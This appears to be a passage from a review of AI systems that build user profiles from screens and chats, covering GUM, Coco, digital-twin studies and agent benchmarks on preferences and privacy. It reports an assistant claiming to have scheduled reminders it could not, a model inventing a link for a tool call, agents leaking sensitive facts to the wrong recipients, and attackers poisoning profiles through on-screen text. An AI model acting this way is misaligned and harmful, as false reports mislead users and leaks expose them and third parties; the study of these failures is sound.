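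The Brier score measures how far those confidence scores are from the truth. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each statement and its truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0. Suppose Marta's profile contains three statements: that she is a nurse (0.9), that she is planning a holiday (0.4) and that money is tight (0.8). Only the first is true. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.27. Most of that comes from the high confidence in the false statement about money. If the confidence in that statement were 0.3, the score would fall to 0.09, although two of the three statements would still be false.

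Giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth, and the version without retrieval did worse than that. The full system did clearly better, but GUM could have scored about 0.18 by giving every statement the same confidence of 76%, and its individual confidence ratings barely improved on that. Much of the remaining error came from true statements that were given low confidence. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* describes this as the safer kind of error, since an underconfident assistant will act more cautiously. Participants judged every statement with a confidence of 10, the top of the scale, to be accurate.

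The team drew each set of ten statements from across the range of confidence, so the 76% is not the share of a whole profile that was right. Participants also skipped any statement they felt violated their privacy, including seven of the 180 from the full system. One person skipped two and was surprised that GUM had named friends. Another skipped three and complained that GUM had treated a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's own interests, with fairly high confidence. Because participants did not rate the statements they skipped, this mistake may not count against the system's accuracy.

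Some accurate statements were unwelcome too. GUM inferred from one participant's delivery receipts that the person valued convenience and would pay for it. "It is not wrong per se, but it feels kind of weird," one person wrote about seeing such things in writing.

### Five people with Gumbo

Several participants objected that email shows only part of a life, so the team installed Gumbo on five people's computers for five days. Gumbo spent the first day building a profile without showing anything, then made suggestions on the other four. All five participants knew someone on the team or one of their acquaintances, because few strangers would agree to such a study. One participant said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing."

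Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent. One participant, who was preparing to move across the country, received a plan that worked backwards from the move-in date, fitted the budget and took the roommate into account, although half of the messages with the roommate were not in English. Another wanted to relate a new theoretical framework to ongoing research, and Gumbo produced an outline in the format this participant usually used for new ideas, without having been given that format. Two of the five participants asked to keep the system.

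About 21% of the suggestions were sensible but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant it had scheduled reminders so he could follow a college game during working hours, but it had no access to a reminder function. It also proposed things that people were already doing or had just finished.

Participants judged 79% of the statements in these profiles to be accurate, slightly more than in the email study. The confidence scores were worse, with a Brier score of 0.28. The paper still describes the profiles as calibrated and again attributes the error to underconfidence, but giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would have produced a better score, 0.25. A program using the profiles in this trial would therefore have lost little by ignoring the confidence scores.

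The profiles contained statements such as "P4 is unhappy with their job" and one saying that a participant might feel stressed by a large number of unread emails. Both participants marked the statements about them as correct, and the one with the unread emails felt validated. Another participant found such statements judgmental, and a third would have hidden any about ability, even true ones, and looked only at the suggestions. The authors suspect that their prompt contributed, because it instructs the model to give truthful assessments, but they also think Gumbo needs candid statements to identify where someone could use help. Hiding the statements would spare people's feelings, but Gumbo would go on using judgments that the people they describe could no longer see or correct.

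The privacy check failed for one participant, who had read about a sensitive subject and discussed it with other people. The check treated this as a sign that the profile could include the subject. Contextual integrity implies the opposite, because telling a friend something doesn't mean agreeing to let software record it. The participant wanted stricter rules than their past behaviour would suggest, and a way to inspect the check's decisions. The *Core API Reference* for General User Models lists the check as off by default in the released code.

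Some participants quickly became less cautious. One worried at first about what to say near the computer, stopped caring after a day, and later wished Gumbo could see their phone too. Shaikh and colleagues expect this pattern to reinforce itself, because people who see that sharing more improves the suggestions have a reason to keep sharing.

### Phones and the next action

A GUM can take in phone data without any change to the system. Shaikh exported exercise logs and the phone's step counts as text files, and GUM inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the user was putting a paper deadline ahead of routine exercise. The deadline was real and visible on the screen. GUM could not have distinguished a deadline from an injury or a phone left on a desk using step counts alone.

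A later Stanford project aimed to predict behaviour directly. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LongNAP to predict a user's next several actions from the most recent ones. They used a month of phone recordings from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, in which a vision-language model had labelled more than 360,000 actions. LongNAP first generates reasoning about what the person is doing and uses it to search a library of its own earlier notes. For instance, if someone has just opened harsh reviews of a research paper, it may find an old note that this person usually messages co-authors to divide up the work. It then revises its reasoning and makes a prediction.

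During training, the software compares the prediction with what the person did. Another language model scores the match from 0 to 1, and notes that led to good predictions go back into the library. These predictions can be checked after a few minutes, whereas GUM's accuracy could only be checked by asking people about themselves.

LongNAP's average score was 39% higher than that of the best alternative and 79% higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. But only 17.1% of the predicted sequences scored at least 0.5, which the researchers count as well aligned. Among the predictions in which LongNAP was highly confident, 26% reached that threshold.

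A score of 0.5 is also a loose match. In one of the paper's examples, a person alternates between a cricket video and a dashboard of machine-learning experiments. A candidate sequence that scores 0.52 has the person switching between the same two activities but gets most of the steps wrong. The record of what people did is also approximate, because a model generated it. When two authors described three short recordings by hand, the best automatic labels scored 0.70 against their descriptions.

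What someone will do can differ from what they want. A system that learns only from behaviour will tend to confuse the two, and better prediction would not fix this. The researchers illustrate the prediction task with someone who has snoozed an alarm three times, and the model predicts another snooze. That may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether a helpful assistant should let the person sleep. The GUM paper raises the same problem with a joke about an assistant that cancels meetings with a supervisor to make time for ice cream.

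### Coco: learning when to interrupt

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), a team from Nvidia and Stanford, describe Coco, an assistant that uses GUM's method to write statements about the user and links each one to the observations that support it. One instruction adapted from GUM defines a decay score of 10 as durable, the reverse of what GUM's published formula requires.

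Coco's main addition is a component that learns from the user's reactions. Every few seconds, a small model looks at recent screenshots and the profile and decides whether to offer help. If the user dismisses an offer, Coco counts the offer as a mistake. It also looks back for times when it should have offered help, such as when the user repeated a task many times or gave up and opened a chatbot. Otherwise, Coco could avoid rejection by never offering help. During idle periods, it uses these mistakes to write new rules for itself or to adjust a small set of the model's weights. People could in principle read the rules but not the weights.

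The team first tested Coco on simulated users, with a language model playing four characters who had different attitudes to help. They measured F1, which is high only if the assistant offers help at most of the right moments and most of its offers are wanted. In the best-performing version, average F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.48. F1 improved mainly for the characters who wanted more help. It rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for an "eager hands-on" user but stayed at 0.39 for a "learning-oriented" user, who wants help only when stuck. False alarms increased from about 5% to 25%. Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to the fact that the model had hardly ever spoken before, but it would matter a lot to someone who dislikes interruptions.

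Ten people then used Coco for a week in their everyday work, and the average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of them received no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six received some after Coco had adapted. The F1 scores are estimates, because Coco could detect a missed opportunity only when the user asked for help, and people often want help without asking. Nobody used a version that did not adapt, so some of the rise may come from people learning how to work with Coco.

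One author used Coco for a week, during which it learned increasingly specific rules about when to help. By the second day, it offered help when "TODO" appeared on the screen. By the fifth, it did so only if the author was filling in the missing part, and not while the author was scrolling through the document to check it. By the seventh, it distinguished between writing new material, where the author welcomed help, and inserting facts the author had already verified.

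One participant's experience shows that Coco's suggestions can change the behaviour it predicts. Coco suggested quiz questions while she was studying. She liked the idea and used it repeatedly, and Coco became better at predicting when she would want a quiz. This is the same feedback loop as with Marta's lentil dishes, though here the quizzes probably helped the participant learn. Coco's measure of success would have risen in the same way if she had taken up a habit that did her no good. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the system could reinforce undesirable patterns, and they recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what it has learned. Several participants had asked to see more of this information.

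### What local storage protects

Shaikh and colleagues argue that people should own their GUMs and run them on their own machines. A company would then have no central store of profiles to sell, search or lose. Gumbo also gives users a page where they can read, edit, delete and add statements, which gives them more direct control than ChatGPT's summary does.

In 2025 this was still largely an aim. The participants' computers stored the statements, but the models ran on data-centre chips that the research team controlled, so the contents of inboxes and screens went to those chips first. The project's website, General User Models, recommends one such chip for people who host the model themselves, but its sample code specifies a model from OpenAI. Someone who built a profile with that model would send OpenAI transcripts of their screen, even though the finished profile was stored on their own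 computer.

Coco comes much closer to the aim. The part that watches the screen ran on a single consumer graphics card, and participants' screen activity stayed on their own devices. But the part that carries out tasks still benefits from larger models in the cloud, and it can search the profile for whatever it needs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that personal details may leave the device at that point. Gumbo has a similar gap because its web searches go through a Google model. A search for clinics or divorce lawyers could disclose much more than one for cheap suits in Chicago.

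Ownership also doesn't stop outsiders from writing to the profile. The phishing email in the first study did so by accident, and an attacker could do it deliberately by getting misleading text onto the user's screen. Every program that relies on the profile would then receive the false information. Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. That would catch some attacks, but it would also make users confirm real changes in their lives, which seem out of character too.

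The hardest privacy problem is other people's information. The wedding invitation came from a friend, and the moving plan drew on a roommate's messages. Suppose a colleague writes to Marta about an illness and asks her to swap a shift. Marta may have agreed to let software read her screen, but the colleague hasn't and probably doesn't know about it. GUM's privacy check takes into account whom a piece of information concerns, but it relies on Marta's habits, which reveal little about what the colleague would accept. Marta can delete the resulting statement if she notices it, but the colleague has no page where they can see it.

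## Simulated copies of real people: how well a profile predicts its subject

Participants in the GUM studies could judge whether a statement about them was true, but their answers did not show whether the profile would help predict something they had not yet revealed. Researchers can test this with a digital twin, a language model that receives data about a real person and answers questions as that person would. They ask the person the same questions and compare the answers. Most twins receive far more information than a chat assistant has about its user, so they show how well a profile can predict a person's answers under good conditions.

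### Twins built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, described in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by building twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and views on subjects such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To question a twin, the software put the person's whole transcript into the model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

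In the main test, the twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They chose the same option as the person 68.85% of the time. Random choices would have matched 27% of the time, since the questions had about four options on average.

People are not perfectly consistent either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their earlier answers. Park and colleagues therefore reported normalised accuracy, which divides the twin's match with the person by the person's match with their own answers:

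normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The twins matched about 122 of the participants' 177 answers (69%), while the participants matched about 144 (81%) when they repeated the survey. The normalised accuracy of 0.85 is the first number divided by the second. This adjustment is reasonable, because no profile can predict an answer that the person gives almost at random. But it raises every score, including poor ones. Random choices would have a normalised accuracy of 0.33. If the participants had repeated only 70% of their answers, the same twins would have scored 0.98 without matching any more answers.

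Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and twins given a paragraph the person had written about themselves scored 0.70. A score of 0.71 corresponds to about 102 correct predictions on 177 questions, so the two-hour interview added roughly 20 correct predictions.

### The Columbia tests

Outsiders could not check much of this, because the interviews were private. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public alternative built by a team at Columbia University. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else. The researchers tested the participants' simulated twins on 88 of these questions, which they had withheld from the twins. The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, and the participants' own consistency after about two weeks was 81.72%.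 Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

This is slightly higher than the interview result, but the scoring is more generous. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 gets 0.83 of a point. With this scoring, random answers scored 59.17%, or 72% after normalisation. The Columbia twins' accuracy was about 56% of the way from that of random answers to the participants' own consistency, compared with about 77% for the interview twins.

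The same group then ran a much harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers compared twins given the full profile with twins given only 14 demographic facts, and with the same model given no information about the person.

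| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The model given no information about the participants scored slightly above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

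The full profile gave no detectable gain in accuracy over the demographic facts. It did raise the correlation to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best version reached 0.232. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the original Columbia test with six other models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30.

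Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, such as 0.78 for personality. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the correlations were calculated. Park's team calculated a correlation across the questions each person answered, whereas Peng's team calculated one across people for each question. A twin can do well on the first calculation by giving typical answers. For example, nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they are helpful than that they start quarrels, so a twin that reproduces this pattern will correlate with almost anybody.

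### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Suppose that Marta and three other people rate how much they worry about money, from 0 to 10. The table compares their answers with those of three invented sets of twins.

| | Own answer | Same answer for all | Shuffled answers | Two points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Chloé | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
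| David | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Group average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Average error | – | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation | – | undefined | 0 | 1 |

The shuffled twins give the same four answers as the people, so a pollster would get the right average and spread. But the answers are matched to the wrong people, and an assistant that relied on Marta's twin would think she worried much more than she does. The twins that answer two points too high get the average wrong but rank the four people correctly. A researcher who asked a few of the people could find the error and subtract two from every twin's answer. The twins that all answer 4 have the lowest average error, although they contain no information about any individual. This is how a model with no profile could come so close to the full twins' accuracy in the Columbia test.

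Something close to the shuffled case occurs in real data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12 experiments from the Columbia dataset. One tested framing, the tendency to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains. The wording shifted people's answers by an average of 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. Among people who saw the same wording, however, the correlation between person and twin was 0.003, so the twins captured almost nothing about who was more inclined to take risks.

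Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the opposite direction from the humans'. Twins can therefore predict individuals comparatively well and still get the average wrong, and a match on the average is little evidence that they predict individuals well.

Twins can also be wrong about the group as a whole. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one set came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight, the polling firm that published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

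### Too little variety, and the wrong kind

In the Columbia studies, the twins' answers varied less from one another than the participants' answers did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also measured the average gap between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Full-profile twins were closer to the model with no profile (0.175) and to demographics-only twins (0.132) than to their own human counterparts (0.252).

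The researchers interpret this as stereotyping, because the twins' answers depended heavily on a few demographic facts even when the prompt contained hundreds of others. If Marta and a colleague had the same age, income, education and politics, their twins would probably agree more often than the two nurses do. The full profile did make the twins differ somewhat more in the ways their subjects differ, which explains its higher correlation.

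The twins gave nearly identical answers to some questions. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those it affects and a vaccine that prevents it but carries a 5% risk of death. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54. Models have difficulty imitating someone who doesn't know a fact that the models can supply. When Zhang and Ma repeated the vaccine question with five other models, refusals ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

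The Columbia twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Pew Research Center, which has experimented with AI estimates of public opinion, describes similar problems in research on whole groups. Such estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. If assistants behave like these twins, their predictions will be least reliable for people who are atypical of their group, for whom a personal profile should add the most.

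### The defence: better data and suitable questions

Park and colleagues answered many of these criticisms in a late 2026 revision of their paper, for which they reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. They found the same distortions in twins given only demographic facts. Those twins gave the same answers as a model with no personal information 75% of the time, and the same answers as the person only 61% of the time. When the twins received both the interview and the person's survey answers, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the model that had no personal information fell to 64%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

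With the richer data, the spread of the twins' answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The accuracy gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, about the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The interview alone did not clearly narrow this gap, and it widened the accuracy gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

These results are serious evidence against the claim that twins inevitably collapse into stereotypes, but they come from favourable conditions. The survey data left out the question being predicted but included other answers from the same survey, which are often closely related. For example, someone's view on one kind of public spending is a good clue to their view on another. The Columbia team had tested its twins on new studies across many subjects, so both groups could be right about their own twins.

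Twins built from the same data predict some kinds of answers better than others. In five economic games about sharing money or entrusting it to others, none of Park and colleagues' twins did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Twins given interviews or survey answers correlated less closely with individual choices (0.45 to 0.50) than twins given only demographic facts (0.56). The researchers suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

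The relevance of the information in a profile can matter more than its quantity. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality test, a selection of closely related information worked almost as well as the full profile, and both did better than demographics alone. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), full profiles also predicted people's ratings of advertising mailers more accurately than demographic profiles did, but the digital twins still reasoned more deliberately than the people they represented.

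Part of the difficulty may be that human behaviour is itself hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the full profiles and real answers of up to 650 participants. The correlation between these models' predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. Hundreds of established psychological and economic questions left most of the differences between people unexplained, so the language model isn't the only weak point. Better data might help, but a longer questionnaire wouldn't necessarily supply it.

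*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds twins from existing survey panels, takes the modest view that every twin loses information about the person and only has to be realistic enough to be useful. That standard suits a company that wants to compare two advertisements before paying for a survey, but it is less reassuring when software makes a decision for one person. Some researchers on this side of the debate also have a commercial interest. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, though they had already designed the study and collected the data.

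### From interviews to chat histories

Marta's profile contains what came up when she asked her assistant for recipes or help with her shifts, rather than answers from an interview. The main problem with such a profile may not be that it is short. In the 2026 revision, removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy on the General Social Survey only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a list of bullet points lowered it to 68.7%. Summaries lowered accuracy more in the original Columbia test, from 71.72% to 68.02%. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) takes this mixed evidence as a sign that a profile's organisation matters as well as its length.

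Coverage is probably a greater problem. Park and colleagues found that even their wide-ranging two-hour interviews contained the answer to only about one survey question in ten. The interviews gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten, and little or no help with the rest. A log of Marta's recipe requests should help an assistant choose her dinner, but it is much less useful for predicting whether she would accept a promotion. The model may instead predict what a typical nurse would do.

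Tests with material that people wrote for other purposes give weaker results than the interviews. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used Facebook posts from 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person. Four older models completed a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person, with and without the posts. The posts helped with only some traits and models. On openness to experience, they reduced GPT-4's average error from 0.58 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, had an error of 0.47 without them.

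GPT-4's error also varied widely between people, from about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of the group to 1.1 points for the least open quarter. Giving the models more text did not reliably reduce their errors. Newer models might make better use of the posts, but a low average error would not prove that they had learned anything about the individual.

Work messages produced somewhat better results in a small study. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a model use group chats and meeting transcripts to rate how 20 coworkers communicate. The ratings agreed moderately with the participants' self-ratings, although the model overrated people on socially desirable traits. Overall, participants preferred workplace replies based on the model's profiles to generic replies and to replies based on their self-ratings, but preferences varied considerably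 between people and situations.

The participants could also see the quotations behind each rating, which helped them find mistakes and led some to change their ratings of themselves. When a profile and its subject disagree, the subject may therefore be the one who is wrong, but they need to see the evidence to judge.

A model can use real ChatGPT histories to guess some of the demographic facts that twins rely on heavily. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested this on 212 people in India. The F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect, were 0.78 for education, 0.54 for age and 0.52 for voting preference. The twins in the interview and Columbia studies started from demographic facts that people had supplied themselves, but an assistant that guesses them could put Marta in the wrong group and then apply that group's stereotype to her.

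A thin profile can also have too much influence. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, summarised the ChatGPT histories of 348 people in 20 lines each and had a model choose films, books or podcasts for them. With the summary, the model chose from fewer topics than when it knew nothing about the person. Twins tend to underuse the details in a long profile, but here the model seems to have focused on a few known interests and overlooked others that the person might have had.

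Even a correct profile may not predict much. Participants judged more than three-quarters of GUM's statements accurate, and most of ChatGPT's saved memories follow from what users typed, but neither finding shows that the profile can predict a new preference. A weak correlation can help a company decide which thousand customers to contact, because the company only needs to do better than chance across the whole list, whereas Marta's assistant has to be right about her in particular. Its developers could test whether the profile helps by answering some of her requests both with and without it, then asking her which answer suits her better.

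## Agents that choose and act from a profile

When an assistant uses Marta's profile to rank recipes, she can scroll past any she doesn't want. But an agent that uses the profile to book a room or write to her landlord may show her only the result, without alternatives to compare it with, and undoing a mistake may cost money or be impossible.

### One booking, from request to tool call

Suppose Marta writes, "Book me a hotel near Lisbon airport for Friday night." To act on this, the model writes tool calls, structured instructions that another program carries out. Each call has a slot for every detail the program needs, and Marta's request fills only some of them:

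```
search_hotels
  near:       Lisbon airport    request
  date:       11 December       request ("Friday")
  nights:     1                 request
  guests:     1                 assumed
  check_in:   early             profile: works nights (stated)
  max_price:  70 euros          profile: money is tight (inferred)

book_hotel
  hotel:      cheapest result
  rate:       non-refundable    profile: money is tight (inferred)
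```

The entry about night shifts probably helps, since Marta may arrive straight from work and want to sleep. The inference about money does more harm here than it did with recipes. The agent uses it to remove every hotel above €70 from the results, so Marta cannot object to losing a quieter one at €85. The agent relies on it again when picking a rate she cannot cancel. The message "Your hotel is booked" would not show her which details came from her and which the agent supplied.

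### Inferring a preference and using it in a tool call

In *UserToolBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents fill such gaps. They built ten user profiles from anonymised records of real interactions, then had language models generate long conversations in which these users ask for help with travel, finance, news and other matters. A user might ask for a hotel near an airport without mentioning a budget. The model that wrote the reference answers could read the profile, but the agents being tested received only the earlier conversations, the request and a list of tools. If the earlier conversations made the missing detail clear, the agent was supposed to use it. Otherwise, it was supposed to ask the user.

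The test has 799 tasks and 170 tools. Strict scoring required an agent to choose the same tools as the reference answer, in the same order and with the same important details. Lenient scoring accepted any valid way of completing the task. The last column gives the strict score on the 278 tasks whose requests lacked necessary information.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Strict, missing information |
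|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.4% | 69.7% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.5% | 72.6% | 32.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.7% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.0% | 64.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 67.7% | 42.2% |

Three smaller models built for tool use had strict scores between 21% and 30%. Across all nine models, the strict score averaged 51% on tasks that needed one tool and 25% on tasks that needed several.

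Yin and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two columns as a failure of personalisation, in which the agents completed the task but not in a way that suited the user. The evidence for this is mixed. Tasks usually have one reference answer, so an agent is marked wrong even if it takes a different route that the user would like just as well. When the team classified the failures of seven models, 82% to 97% involved errors in the order of steps or in passing information between them. Only 5% to 17% involved a missed implicit preference, although the team argues that such a miss often shows up later as a wrong choice of tool.

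Their detailed example of a failure also has little to do with preferences. The owner of a home-décor business asked for the author and publication date of a news article mentioned earlier, but hadn't saved the link. A GPT model made up a plausible link and passed it to the tool that fetches article details, although it also had a search tool that would have found the real one. This is a serious fault in an agent, but any user would have wanted the real article.

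GPT-5.4 had the best score on tasks with missing information, though it failed more than half of them, and it had the worst overall score of the six larger models. Qwen 3.6 Plus got 58% of the single-tool tasks right but only 20% of the tasks with missing information. Skill with tools is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will ask for missing information when it needs to.

### Preferences that change

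*UserToolBench* mostly treats preferences as fixed, but they can change in *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Chinese delivery and booking company Meituan and several universities. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. Each user makes a series of requests for food deliveries, local services or travel, which the agent handles with a set of 66 tools. Between requests, the agent receives new chats and records of what the user searched for, ordered or reviewed. These records may reveal a new preference or the end of an old one. About a fifth are noise, such as an order placed for somebody else.

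Agents attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 50% of attempts, when it had the user's whole history in its input. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of tasks, so users could not count on consistent results. Its success rate fell to 45% when it worked from a summary it had to keep rewriting, and to 43% when software retrieved past records that resembled the request. More reasoning before acting did not reliably help either. Kimi K2.6's success rate fell from 38% to 29% when it reasoned more.

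The researchers also gave agents the correct preferences for each task, so they had nothing to infer. The DeepSeek models then averaged 53% and the Claude models 51%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in applying a profile, even when every entry is right. In a review of two DeepSeek models' failures, the agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user.

An agent that finds only some of a user's preferences can make the wrong choice. In one example, a woman asked for a bowl of *tong sui*, a Cantonese sweet soup, to be delivered to her home. Her history showed that she loved durian and preferred delivery from shops rated at least 4.3. Two shops sold the same durian soup, one rated 5.0 for ¥26 and the other rated 4.0 for ¥24. An agent working from a rewritten summary had both preferences and ordered from the 5.0 shop. An agent using retrieval found the records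 about durian but missed the rule about ratings, because that rule does not resemble a request for dessert. It ordered from the 4.0 shop without looking up the rating, and told her it remembered that she was a "durian fiend". Because this remark was accurate, it could easily have made her trust the rest of the choice.

The same search returned a spicy Sichuan meal from 2023 as a close match, although she had since given up spicy food and the summary had recorded the change. Retrieval by similarity does not check whether a later record has replaced an earlier one, so agents that rely on it are at particular risk of using outdated information.

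Some tasks required the agent to ask a question. For example, one user can drink strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. When the user asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting on the 26th, the agent has to find out when the meeting starts. The Claude models averaged 27% on these tasks, compared with 46% on ordinary ones, and the DeepSeek models averaged 28%, compared with 44%.

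On the ordinary tasks, though, agents have little reason to ask questions, because the language model playing the user has no access to the user's preferences. In the successful soup order, the agent offered three shops and the simulated user replied that any of them was fine. A real customer who cared about ratings might have said so. The scores therefore measure how well agents guess from history, and they probably understate what an agent could achieve with a well-chosen question. Both tests also used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

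### When no entry fits the request

An agent may also have to fill a slot when the history contains no matching entry, only indirect clues. VIBE-Bench, the test in which models chose how to comfort a user, examines the same problem, although Jiang and colleagues scored written answers and classifications, not tool use.

Accuracy at choosing a strategy was 21% with no history and rose only to 23% when the history was searched for passages similar in meaning to the request. When the researchers stated the user's personality outright, two fine-tuned models chose correctly only 21% and 22% of the time. In a second task, models had to judge whether a person's hobbies fitted the interests that psychologists associate with their job. Accuracy was 50% with no history, the same as guessing, and 62% with a short summary of the person. Fine-tuning raised it to 84%, so models can learn some of these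 links from examples.

Marta's profile contains her diet, her shifts and a guess about her finances, but an agent can't tell from these whether she would pay extra for a room away from the runway. If it assumed she would choose what nurses usually choose, it would repeat the digital twins' stereotyping.

### Telling the wrong person

Agents also write to other people, and a detail that helps in one message can do harm in another. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured how often models revealed stored facts to the wrong recipient. They invented ten people with about 147 stored facts each and had models write messages for them to landlords, doctors, employers and others. A typical message needed about seven of the facts, while about 84 were inappropriate for it. GPT-5 labelled the facts for each message, judging them from the standpoint of people with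 three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so the test covers fairly clear violations.

In a message to a landlord about a lease, the model revealed that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. In a message to emergency-room staff, it mentioned a bonus that an employer was withholding. Models often identified the right subject but included too much information about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it should not have received.

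The model made five attempts at each of a user's messages. The main score is the share of sensitive facts that it revealed, in any of those attempts, to someone who should not have had them.

| Model | Sensitive facts revealed | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
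| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These figures are much higher than the risk in a single message, because one slip anywhere is enough to count. If a fact has probability p of appearing in any one message where it does not belong, and the messages are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

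With p at 1% and 40 messages, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the sensitive facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Five attempts at each raised the 40-task figure to 25.1%. Since a person normally sends a message once, 9.6% is the fairer estimate for an agent that sends whatever it writes. That is still a lot of sensitive information to reveal about someone who uses an agent every week.

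GPT-5 leaked less when told to share as little as possible, but it also left out facts that the recipient needed. The standard prompt may have encouraged disclosure, since it included the instruction that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". But the researchers had copied that part from OpenAI's own template, so the pressure was realistic. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that many labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that some of the memories make sense only when read together.

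Later work suggests that training can succeed where instructions failed. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to judge what each recipient should learn. Over 48 tasks it revealed less than 5% of the sensitive facts in *CIMemories*, compared with about 26% before training. Agents that work with company documents have similar problems. In the *CI-Work* test, their violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and agents that did more of the task often disclosed more.

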